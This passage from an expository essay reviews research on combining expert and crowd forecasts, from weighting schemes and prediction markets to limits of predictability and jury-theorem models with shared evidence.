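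The researchers then set the weights using 80% of the test questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, on a score that rewards ranges for being both reliable and narrow. The improvement came from narrower ranges, although the equally weighted panels were slightly more reliable.

For point forecasts, the method of pooling the experts' answers mattered more than the weight each expert received. The simplest method averages the experts' middle estimates. The alternative combines their full probability distributions and takes the median of the result. Suppose one expert is nearly certain that a quantity is between 0 and 1, and another that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider almost impossible, while averaging their probabilities leaves nearly all the probability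 on the two original ranges.

In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but combining their probability distributions gave medians quite close to 200.

Across the studies, combining distributions reduced the typical error by 32% with equal weights and by 39% with performance weights, compared with averaging the middle estimates. (The paper describes these as 46% and 65% reductions, but those figures are how much larger the error from averaging the middle estimates was than the error from each of the other methods.) Weighting by performance therefore removed only about 12% of the error that remained with equal weights. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the comparison appears to use the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

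The remaining errors were large. Only 94 of 569 performance-weighted forecasts, or 17%, were within 10% of the true value, compared with 81 of the equally weighted ones.

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined 40 panels with at least ten members each, 698 experts in all, and found that averaging a panel's middle estimates was hardly better than picking one expert at random. Cooke also reports that in the earlier 49 studies, the average error was 3.8 times the true value when the experts' distributions were weighted equally and 2.2 times when they were weighted by performance, a reduction of 42%. A few very large errors can dominate these averages, so they are a poor guide to the error of a typical forecast.

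Cooke concludes that people who want better forecasts should look for better experts rather than bigger crowds. The evidence for choosing experts carefully is good, but the simple average is an especially weak baseline for these questions because experts' estimates sometimes differed from the truth by factors of thousands or more. A geometric mean might have closed some of the gap without any test questions, as it did for the students in Zurich.

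### Polls against prediction markets

Some of the best evidence on pooling probabilities comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast elections, conflicts and other events.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study led by the psychologist Pavel Atanasov, compared prediction markets with polls. Researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market, to state probabilities on their own, or to state them after discussion in a team. The participants forecast 261 events over two seasons. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, teams had up to 15 members, and the researchers moved the most accurate forecasters into a separate group after each season.

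The market was more accurate than a simple average of the polls in both seasons. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for over- or underconfidence. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov says the polls' error was then 10–20% lower than the market's, which means 80–90% of the market's error remained. He adds that a record of about 20 questions was enough to usefully identify better forecasters.

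Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) made a closer comparison in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* by using the same people for both methods. Whenever any of 535 traders placed an order in a prediction market, they also had to state how likely they thought the event was. The researchers pooled these probabilities for 113 questions, adding one improvement at a time and using settings they had chosen with an earlier year's data. The table shows half their Brier scores, which use Brier's original scale from 0 to 2.

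| Pooled forecast | Brier score | Error removed compared with the simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.142 | – |
| Most recent fifth of them only | 0.125 | 12% |
| As above, with more weight for people with good records | 0.109 | 23% |
| As above, and extremized | 0.105 | 26% |
| Market price | 0.114 | 20% |
| Average of the market price and the extremized forecast | 0.105 | 26% |

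The full method removed about a quarter of the simple average's error. Most of that reduction came from dropping old forecasts and favouring skilled forecasters, while extremizing lowered the error by only a further 3%. On these figures, the full method's error was 7.5% lower than the market's, though the paper reports 12%. The difference was not statistically significant.

The average of the extremized forecast and the market price was significantly more accurate than the price alone, so the stated probabilities contained information that the price did not reflect. Extremizing the price did not make it more accurate, possibly because traders can see the current price and other people's orders, so the price already combines some of the information that different traders hold.

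Larger improvements usually involve better forecasters as well as better pooling. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that the Good Judgment Project's best method beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%. But the project had also trained its forecasters, put them in teams and grouped the best together, so pooling alone probably does not explain the whole difference. The method's forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time.

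In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) found that simple averaging in these tournaments worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while markets and more complex methods also reduced bias and made better use of the panel's information.

The market results may not apply to large exchanges where people trade with real money. Tournament participants competed for rankings, and Atanasov acknowledges that strong financial incentives and thousands of traders might make a market more accurate.

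The best method also depended on how soon the answer would be known. In the first half of the time each question was open, Dana and colleagues found a Brier score of 0.116 for the full polling method and 0.136 for the market. In the second half, the market was slightly ahead, at 0.093 to the polls' 0.096, and the polls had become somewhat overconfident. Forecasters may have had more evidence in common by then, which would make the same amount of extremizing excessive. From the first half to the second, the market's error fell by 32% and the polls' by 18%, presumably because of news that no pooling method could have supplied earlier.

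## How much of the remaining error could no one have avoided?

Researchers cannot tell from a panel's forecasts alone how much of its error was unavoidable, because a mistake that every member makes affects the errors in the same way as a surprise that nobody could have foreseen. Some therefore simulate worlds in which they control the role of chance. Others give many teams the same data to see whether any can predict well, or use forecasters' records to estimate how much of their error comes from bias, noise and missing information.

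Much of this research measures accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecasts)/(mean squared error of always forecasting the average)

Perfect forecasts have an R² of 1, and forecasting the average every time scores 0. The best R² anyone has achieved sets an upper limit on unavoidable error. If someone reliably achieves 0.4, at most 60% of the variation was impossible to predict. The true share could be smaller, because a better forecaster might predict more of the variation.

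### Skill and luck on Twitter

Martin and colleagues define the limit on prediction in terms of skill and luck. Skill means all the stable attributes of a person or product that affect its success, including those that nobody can observe directly. Luck is the randomness that remains. The limit is then:

highest possible R² = 1 − (average variance in success among things with the same skill)/(total variance in success)

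Suppose half of all songs are good enough to sell 20,000 copies on average, and the other half average 10,000. Measured in thousands of copies, this difference in quality produces a variance of 25. If luck adds a variance of 75, even someone who knows exactly which songs are good can't achieve an R² above 0.25.

To see how well real predictions could do, the researchers collected 852 million tweets from February 2015, each linking to one of 100 popular English-language websites. They tried to predict how many times users would share each tweet, using only information available before it appeared. They trained a statistical model on the first three weeks of tweets and tested it on the last week.

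| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| The tweet's content, and how often users had shared the same link before | Below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers | Almost 0.2 |
| As above, plus how often others had shared the user's earlier tweets | 0.42 |
| The same, for the 183 million tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

Predictions based only on the user's past success were almost as accurate as those based on all the information. Martin and colleagues infer that much of the unexplained variation is due to chance, though they accept that other data or methods might do better. The extra information may also have added little because it overlapped with past success.

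They also cite an earlier model whose predictions were very accurate on average but explained only about a third of the variation between individual tweets, and they take this as a sign that chance caused some of its errors. But good calibration is weak evidence of that. If it rains on 30% of mornings, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, however predictable the rain is.

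The researchers then simulated a network of 7 million users with a Twitter-like distribution of followers. Each simulated post had an infectiousness, meaning the average number of other users each user passed it on to. They ran every combination of post and starting user 1,000 times. Runs of the same combination started under identical conditions, so any differences between them were due to luck.

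When all posts were equally infectious, at levels that matched the average reach of real tweets, someone who knew the infectiousness and the starting user could achieve an R² of about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% around an average of 0.2, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60.

Differences in skill can make success harder to predict. According to Martin and colleagues, the likely reason is that highly infectious posts have larger and more erratic results. In a simple model where each user independently passes a post to 0.2 others on average, the post reaches 1.25 people on average, with a variance of 0.4. If each user instead passes it to 0.8 others on average, it reaches five people on average, with a variance of 100.

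Small errors in a forecaster's knowledge also lowered the limit. With an average infectiousness of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error in estimated infectiousness rose from 20% to 30%. The paper describes all posts in this test as equally infectious. A forecaster who knew that could ignore the faulty estimates, so the result presumably applies to one who doesn't.

The simulation separates luck from ignorance exactly, but only for the simulated network. Which limit applies to Twitter depends on how much the infectiousness of real posts varies, which the study did not measure. The real model's R² of 0.48 is below both limits, 0.60 and 0.93, so some of its error may have been avoidable. Martin and colleagues nevertheless think practical limits are closer to what their model achieved, because nobody has perfect knowledge of a post's quality. They acknowledge that their simulation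 greatly simplifies how posts spread.

The limit also applies only to forecasts made before a tweet appears. Knowing how often a tweet was shared in its first hour makes it much easier to predict how widely it will spread, because early success tends to bring more success.

How much luck researchers find also depends on how they define it. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, modelled contests in which a coin toss settles some games and skill affects the rest. In their games of skill, the stronger side's chance of winning rises gradually with the gap between the two sides, whereas the coin-toss model of sports leagues assumes that the stronger side always wins. In most of the sports and games they studied, including basketball, tennis and chess, they found little evidence of luck in the coin-toss sense. Weaker players often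 win because they are only slightly weaker. Two models can therefore include different amounts of luck and still predict that the favourite will lose equally often.

### A contest to predict children's lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested how well many teams could predict outcomes for the same children from the same data, since nobody can run a child's life 1,000 times. The data came from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and children, visited the children's homes and given psychological tests. By the time the children were nine, the dataset contained 12,942 variables for 4,242 families.

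In this contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams predicted six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. The teams built their models using the outcomes for half the families. The organisers kept other families' outcomes secret and used them to score the predictions. This was easier than a real forecast made when the children were nine, because the teams could learn from other children who had already turned 15.

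The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. For grades it was 0.19, so the best team's root mean squared error was only 10% lower than if it had forecast the average for every child.

The organisers also tested a simple formula with four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome at age nine, or a closely related measure. The best teams did only slightly better than this formula, and many teams did worse.

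As with new ventures, a poor score does not necessarily make predictions useless when the event is rare. Only about 6% of the families in the training data had experienced an eviction. Job loss and job training were much more common, at 21% and 23%. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which re-examines the contest, notes that R² is hard to compare across outcomes with different base rates.

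The teams used a wide range of methods, but their predictions were very similar. For every outcome, even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. Combining the predictions therefore improved accuracy very little.

All the teams also made large errors on the same few families. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of an error depended much more on the family than on the method. Any weak forecast of a rare event produces this pattern, so it doesn't show that some lives are inherently unpredictable. For example, someone who gives every family a 6% chance of eviction has a squared error of 0.88 for each family that is evicted and less than 0.004 for each family that is not.

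Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables. She thought it was too early to know which.

### Why were the children's grades so hard to predict?

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the contest's best model had predicted. The main interviewer in each case did not know the child's actual or predicted grades, which ran from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

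They divide prediction error into two parts:

mean squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who have the same recorded data. Learning error is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average for such people. If the grades of children with identical records average 3.0 with a variance of 0.4, a model that predicts 2.8 for all of them has an irreducible error of 0.4 and a learning error of 0.04.

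The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. Some important events happened after the children were nine. A girl the researchers call Bella lost her father unexpectedly, and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. A boy called Charles had a grade average of 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15 because he attended online school from the basement that term and often played video games there. His mother ended the arrangement and his grades recovered.

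Other facts existed by age nine, but the study had not recorded them. Lola's average was 3.75, against a forecast of 3.04. Her mother's life was unstable when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, and her grandparents gave her an address that let her attend a better school. The study had recorded some other facts too crudely. At age nine, Hennessey told the interviewer that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the most negative answer available, but it was too crude to show how badly they fought. Her average was 1.25, against a forecast of 2.71.

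"Irreducible" is therefore a misleading name for this error if it suggests that nobody could have done better. A researcher who had asked about Lola's neighbour could have reduced it. Only events after age nine could not have been observed when the forecast was made, and some of those might have been partly foreseeable. Charles's bad term shows that the choice of outcome also matters, because his average grades over several years would have been easier to predict than his grades in one term.

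Learning error was probably large too. The teams had to learn how 12,942 variables affect school performance from the grades of only 2,121 children. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables, a model that included only the effects of each variable and each pair would have 500,500 quantities to estimate. Data on more children would reduce learning error. Adding variables would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the model would have more to estimate.

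Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of missing variables that would have made the predictions much better. They also did not estimate how large either kind of error was. Interviews are a poor way to measure that, since people who know how a life turned out can usually find something to explain it. Methods newer than those used in the 2017 contest might reduce learning error, but no method can distinguish between two children whose records are identical.

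### Bias, missing information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides the error differently, using only forecasts and outcomes. It illustrates its model with a game in which forecasters estimate the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. The table adds the expected Brier score for several forecasters.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score |
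|---|---|---|
| Sees neither toss | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss, but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0% or 60% | 0.130 |
| Sees the first toss and an unrelated one, and thinks both count | 0% or 100% | 0.250 |
| Sees both tosses | 0% or 100% | 0 |

The forecaster in the third row is biased, because their forecasts are too high on average. The forecaster in the fourth row is noisy, because their forecasts are right on average but move up and down with a toss that has no effect on the outcome. This forecaster knows as much as the one in the second row but scores twice as badly. They would score better even if they ignored both tosses and always said 25%.

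For real events, the researchers extend the partial information model, in which an event happens if all the evidence, past and future, adds up to a positive total. Call this total Z* and the forecaster's impression of it Z. If Z* has a variance of 1, then:

- bias = average of Z − average of Z*
- information = covariance of Z and Z*, from 0 (none) to 1 (everything)
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

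The extended model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. It also treats everyone in a group as having the same expected bias, information and noise, so it describes groups rather than individuals.

Satopää and colleagues applied this model to the Good Judgment Project's forecasts of political and economic events. They used yes-or-no questions, phrased so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. They analyzed forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. The project had randomly assigned forecasters to receive training in probability and to work in teams, but its superforecasters were the top 2% of forecasters each year.

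The last three columns of the table show how much each improvement reduced the expected Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

| Comparison | Actual Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with training, compared with those without | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Teams with training, compared with individuals with training | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
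| Superforecasters, compared with other teams with training | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise reduction was the largest factor in every case. This was unexpected for the training, which was designed to reduce biases such as overconfidence and neglect of base rates. The researchers suggest that learning to start from base rates also made people's forecasts more consistent. The estimates are not exact, partly because the model explains only some of the improvement in the last two rows. The noise estimates could also include systematic errors that the model doesn't describe, although the researchers' tests on simulated data make this less likely.

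In this model, noise is estimated to account for about half of forecasters' total error, and bias and missing information for about a quarter each. These shares don't show how much of the error was unavoidable. "Full information" in the model means omniscience, so missing information includes both news that had not happened yet and facts that the forecaster could have looked up.

The percentages also depend on how the error is divided. The effect of removing bias, noise or missing information depends on which of the others remain, so Satopää and colleagues averaged the results over all six possible orders. For individuals without training, this attributes 16% of the error to missing information, but the share varies widely with the order. The model's equations give such a person an expected Brier score of about 0.24. Removing all the bias and noise first would reduce it to about 0.12, so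 half the error would remain. Adding full information first would raise the score slightly, to 0.25, because the forecaster would become certain of every answer while still being biased and noisy.

Comparing superforecasters with untrained individuals shows more directly how much error was avoidable. On the same 140 questions, the superforecasters had an error score of 0.08 and the untrained individuals 0.19. Unless the superforecasters were lucky, at most about 40% of the untrained individuals' error was unavoidable 30 days before the answer was known. Some of the information the untrained individuals lacked was also obtainable, since they had 0.32 on the model's information scale from 0 to 1, while the superforecasters had 0.60.

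These results describe individual forecasts. Averaging removes much of the noise, so bias and missing information make up a larger share of a big panel's error.

### Does it matter that many methods fail?

When very different methods reach the same accuracy, the remaining error is less likely to come from a fault in any one of them. But the methods may all lack the same facts. The 160 teams worked from one dataset, from which the organisers had removed genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy. If a child's neighbourhood made a large difference, every team would have missed part of that effect. The football evidence is somewhat stronger here, because bookmakers had information that the statistical models lacked and still did only slightly better.

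No finite number of failed forecasting methods can prove that something is unpredictable, because it may depend on something forecasters haven't discovered. Suppose a computer program produces a long series of heads and tails from a secret starting number. Every statistician who studies the series might do no better than to give heads a 50% chance each time, but anyone who knows the program and the number can predict every toss.

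Adding variables one at a time can also be misleading. Two facts may be useless individually but reveal the answer together, like the two coin flips that experts saw separately. So although adding more information about tweets produced only a small gain, some combination that nobody has tried could still produce a large one.

If even one forecaster reliably beats a claimed limit on accuracy when predicting new events, the limit was too low. The forecaster must record the predictions before the outcomes are known, and make enough of them that luck is an unlikely explanation. Lundberg and colleagues regard such advance predictions, along with contests scored on hidden data, as the strongest kind of evidence about predictability.

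Failed predictions are stronger evidence of a limit when researchers have given the forecasters a better chance of success. If a new kind of data, such as school records or medical histories, did not improve predictions of children's grades, it would be harder to blame the remaining error on missing variables. If a model's accuracy is still rising as it learns from more families, some of its error comes from having learned from too few. If accuracy has stopped rising, the model may be close to the limit for its data and method, but different data could still raise that limit.

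The best evidence for a minimum amount of unavoidable error comes from repeating the same situation. Suppose many users each post two equally good links under the same conditions, and luck affects the two posts independently. If the two posts' share counts have a correlation of 0.6 across users, no forecast based on the users, links and conditions can have an R² above 0.6. The other 40% of the variation occurs even when everything the forecaster could know is the same.

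Real repetitions rarely happen under identical conditions. A big news story might draw attention away from the second post, and a forecaster who knew about the story could have allowed for it. Simulations avoid this problem, but their results depend on the model. Weather researchers can repeat simulations as often as they like and understand much of the physics, but they still disagree about whether the limit on forecasts is two weeks or longer.

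## How should a model represent what a panel of experts knows?

Nobody can measure exactly how much of a panel's error is unavoidable, but anyone who models experts formally has to make an assumption about it. Giving the experts perfect signals means assuming they make no errors. If the modeler gives them imperfect signals but treats their errors as independent, a large panel will still be almost as accurate as one with perfect signals.

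### Perfect and imperfect signals

Let X be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, and let S be the signal an expert receives, which is also 1 or 0. P(S = 1 | X = 1) stands for the chance that the signal is 1 if the event happens. A signal is:

- perfect if P(S = 1 | X = 1) = 1 and P(S = 0 | X = 0) = 1
- imperfect if either probability is below 1

A perfect signal reveals the outcome regardless of the prior probability, but the effect of an imperfect signal depends on that prior. For example, if an event has a prior probability of 10% and a signal is right 80% of the time whether or not the event happens, a signal of 1 raises the probability to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%.

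A model of a panel must also specify how likely each combination of signals is. Lin and Chen use one joint distribution over all the signals and the outcome. Each expert knows how their own signal relates to the outcome and reports the resulting probability, but nobody knows the whole distribution. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of experts, so modellers usually simplify this distribution.

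Decision analysts use both kinds of signal. They call an expert with perfect signals a clairvoyant, whose advice is worth the expected value of perfect information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that analysts usually measure this value in money for someone who is indifferent to risk, but that it has several definitions for people who are not.

van Dorp and Mazzuchi (2006), in *Value of Information*, give an example. An investor can buy a risky stock with an average profit of $580, buy a safer one with an average profit of $540, or earn $500 from a savings account. The market has a 50% chance of rising, a 30% chance of staying flat and a 20% chance of falling. With a clairvoyant's help, the investor would buy the risky stock only before a rise and otherwise use the savings account, earning $1,000 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth $420. An imperfect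 expert who correctly predicts 80% of rises, 70% of flat markets and 60% of falls would increase the average profit to $822, so this expert's advice is worth $242.

Some economists who model expert advice assume perfect signals so that they can concentrate on the experts' motives. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies two perfectly informed experts who want to sway a decision maker. Voting theorists usually assume that signals are imperfect and that mistakes are independent given the correct answer.

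### Why aren't independent mistakes enough?

The Condorcet jury theorem (1785) concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. It assumes that every voter has the same chance p of being right, that p is above 50%, and that the voters' mistakes are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), because the share of correct votes gets closer to p. If p is 51%, a large enough group will almost always have about 51% correct votes, which is a majority.

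*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) puts the chance that a majority of 100,000 such voters is right at about 0.99999999987, or roughly one mistake in eight billion decisions.

Replacing perfect signals with independent imperfect ones changes a model very little if the panel is large. If each expert is right 65% of the time, a majority vote of 11 is right 85% of the time and a majority vote of 101 is right 99.9% of the time. Real panels do not improve this much with size. For example, a majority vote of 94 media experts picked only 67% of NFL winners.

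Experts can make correlated mistakes even if they never communicate. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to one another. If published accounts make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable advisers will be wrong. The advisers may also share a faulty theory, such as the belief that the prices of certain financial contracts seldom fall together. Even bad weather could correlate their mistakes by giving them all headaches.

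The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls the idea that huge groups are infallible untenable, and suggests that theorems that imply this might be arguments against their own premises. More recent research lets voters act strategically, for example by considering when their own vote would be decisive. But according to Dietrich and Spiekermann, it still assumes that voters' private information is independent.

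### Jurors who see the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004) offer a simple fix in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In their model, the truth affects the evidence, and the evidence affects the votes. The jurors make independent mistakes in reading the evidence, but misleading evidence misleads all of them. For example, the wind might blow an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. A larger jury can't correct for this, because courts require all jurors to rely on the same evidence.

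Suppose that the evidence points to the truth with probability 0.75, and that each expert reads it correctly with probability 0.8. An expert is right after correctly reading good evidence or misreading misleading evidence:

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

For a panel, the chance that a majority reads the evidence correctly replaces 0.8. The table compares the result with that of a panel whose members are also right 65% of the time but make independent mistakes.

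| Experts | Majority reads the evidence correctly | Majority is right | Majority is right if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 90% | 70% | 72% |
| 5 | 94% | 72% | 76% |
| 11 | 99% | 74% | 85% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 75% | 99.9% |

When the experts share the same evidence, the ceiling on the panel's accuracy is 75%. Dietrich and List prove more generally that if each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence correctly, then as the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

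The two models also differ in what one expert's mistake implies about the others. Suppose an observer knows that a defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote "not guilty". If mistakes are independent, the eleventh juror still has a 65% chance of being right. If the jurors share evidence, ten wrong votes make it almost certain that the evidence is misleading, so the eleventh juror's chance falls to about 20%.

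Agreement is also weaker evidence. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, even a unanimous vote can't raise the chance of guilt above 75%. A court that requires 95% certainty could not convict even if ten million jurors all voted guilty, as Dietrich and List point out for cases of this kind.

In this model, jurors' misreadings are private error, which a large panel removes. If the police overlooked a witness, a better investigation could have raised the ceiling above 75%. But if no further evidence was obtainable, 75% is also the predictability limit.

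### Other ways to include shared error

In some models, voters copy an opinion leader. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews this research and credits Boland and colleagues with showing in 1989 that one very influential source can limit a group's accuracy, however large the group. A weaker influence may only slow the group's improvement as it grows. Suppose that everyone's own judgement is right 65% of the time and each voter copies the leader with some fixed probability. If that probability is below 23%, a large enough group will outvote the leader when the leader is wrong. If it is higher, a large group will repeat the leader's mistakes and be right only 65% of the time.

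Other models make the votes correlated without specifying a leader. In 1992 Krishna Ladha derived conditions under which a majority beats the average voter despite correlated votes. The following year Ladha modeled votes as conditionally independent given a common random influence, such as a shared source of information. According to Braha and de Aguiar, Ladha found that majorities still beat individuals under broad conditions, but their advantage shrinks as the correlation rises.

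For point forecasts, a modeller can add a common error term:

signal = outcome + common error + private error

If both errors average zero and are unrelated, the averaging formula applies, and the variance of the common error is the panel ceiling.

For yes-or-no questions, the correlation between experts' mistakes does not determine the ceiling by itself. Braha and de Aguiar credit Serguei Kaniovski with showing in 2010 that groups with the same individual accuracy and the same correlations can have very different majority accuracy. Consider two panels whose members are right 75% of the time and whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.21:

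- On the first panel, the questions vary in difficulty. Each expert has a 95% chance of being right on half of them and a 55% chance on the others. A panel of 11 is right 82% of the time, and one of 1,001 is right almost always.
- On the second panel, the evidence is misleading for 11% of questions, and each expert reads it correctly 82% of the time. A panel of 11 is right about 89% of the time, and larger panels are hardly any better.

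The first panel's accuracy has no ceiling below 100%, because its members are more likely to be right than wrong even on the hard questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the general rule for groups whose members are equally competent and whose mistakes are independent once their shared circumstances are taken into account. As such a group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which each member is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which each has an even chance.

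### How does the choice of signal affect decisions?

Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining or losing 100, so its expected profit is zero. Someone with perfect information would go ahead only when the project was going to succeed, and would earn 50 on average. Following advice that is right with probability q is worth 50(2q − 1) on average.

One expert from the shared-evidence panel is therefore worth 15, three are worth about 20, and an unlimited number are worth 25. Clemen and Winkler found a similar gap between the value of many dependent sources and that of perfect information.

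A model that assumes experts make independent mistakes would give the correct value for the first expert, but it would give 35 instead of 24 for 11 experts, and almost 50 instead of 25 for 101. A firm that relied on it could pay nearly twice what the advice is worth.

It might also spend the money on more experts when better evidence would help more. If experts make independent mistakes, a large enough panel makes better evidence unnecessary. In the shared-evidence model, however, raising the chance that the evidence is right from 75% to 85% would increase the value of an unlimited panel from 25 to 35, an increase that no number of extra experts could produce.

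The choice of signal also affects what the firm does after hearing the advice. Suppose 11 experts all predict success. The firm can buy insurance that pays 100 if the project fails. Later, a separate test that is right 80% of the time predicts failure. The table shows what the firm would conclude under each assumption.

| Assumption about the experts | Chance of success after 11 favourable opinions | Expected payout from insurance | Chance of success after the unfavourable test |
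|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect signals | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Independent mistakes, each expert right 65% of the time | 99.9% | 0.1 | 99.6% |
| Shared evidence, right 75% of the time | 75% | 25 | 43% |

If the insurance costs 10, a firm that assumes perfect or independent signals will reject it, although the insurance's expected payout is 25 if the experts share their evidence. The firm will also continue after the unfavourable test, when the project's expected loss is about 14. The firm makes both mistakes because it is too sure of the panel's opinion.

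### Setting the numbers from data

Van Dorp and Mazzuchi advise setting an expert's accuracy from past performance, with a separate probability for each outcome. Separate probabilities matter most for rare events. In the earlier example, the panel picked 10 of the 20 successful ventures among 1,000, along with 90 failures. The chance of a favourable signal is therefore 50% for a venture that will succeed and 9% for one that will fail, a difference that a single accuracy figure would hide.

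The next number to estimate is the correlation between the experts' mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated it for a panel of nine AI judges that labelled about 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' mistakes was 0.39. By the formula for averages with correlated errors, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. About half of these errors came from using the label "contradiction" too often, so at least some of the shared error followed a pattern that users might be able to correct.

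For a shared-evidence model in which both outcomes are equally hard to predict, the experts' average accuracy and the correlation between their mistakes are enough to work out the other numbers. Let q be the average accuracy of one expert, r the correlation, a the chance of reading the evidence correctly, and e the chance that the evidence is right. Then:

- (2a − 1)² = (2q − 1)² + 4rq(1 − q)
- 2e − 1 = (2q − 1)/(2a − 1)

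If experts are right 65% of the time and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.30, these equations give a ≈ 0.8 and e ≈ 0.75, as in the example.

The correlation can be misleading, so the modeller should also compare the accuracy of random groups of different sizes with the model's predictions. If accuracy keeps rising with group size past the predicted ceiling, the correlation may have come from differences in difficulty, as on the first of the two panels with a correlation of 0.21.

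How often experts disagree can also help show whether they make errors independently. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often independent advisers should split. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two should take each side on 61% of questions, even though the majority is almost always right. A real panel that splits less often may share errors. But easy questions and differences in skill can also reduce disagreement, so Sasahara and colleagues recommend adjusting for both before inferring shared errors.

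The NFL predictions show how to fit the model when only accuracy figures are available. A typical media expert picked about 64.5% of winners, and the majority of all 94 picked 67.4%. If a panel that large has nearly reached its ceiling, e is about 0.67 and a is about 0.92. This would mean that the experts read the evidence well, but that it pointed to the wrong team in about a third of the games. The model also predicts a correlation of about 0.66 between the experts' mistakes, which anyone with their individual picks could check. A single season is a small sample, so the ceiling could easily be three percentage points higher or lower.

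Estimates like these apply only to similar questions with similar forecast horizons. Accuracy usually falls as the horizon lengthens, as it did for the weather and the US economy, so a model that covers several fields or horizons needs a separate accuracy ceiling for each. The model should stay simple within each field or horizon, because records of past forecasts are often short.

### When is a perfect signal good enough?

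Assuming that experts have perfect signals makes a model much easier to solve. One expert with a perfect signal knows as much as a thousand, so the modeller does not need to specify how their signals are related. This is useful when the model is about something other than the experts' information. In Krishna and Morgan's model, the decision maker does not learn everything the experts know in any equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone). Since the experts have perfect signals, this failure must come from their motives.

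The value of a perfect signal is also an upper bound on the value of any imperfect one. Richard de Neufville tells students on an MIT course that perfect information is "totally hypothetical" but lets them rule out any test that costs more than perfect information would be worth. A firm considering the project that gains or loses 100 can reject a market survey priced at 60 without checking its accuracy, because even a perfect survey would be worth only 50.

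The assumption does little harm when the outcome is nearly settled. If experts are right 99% of the time, their advice on the project is worth 49, close to the value of perfect information. Some questions may have no unavoidable error. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of mathematicians voting on whether a conjecture is true. Logic determines the answer, although the mathematicians can still all make the same mistake.

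In one special case, independent imperfect signals might justify near-certainty. If doctors can run as many separate tests on a patient as they like, each test may add evidence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that something about the patient's body could make every test unreliable.

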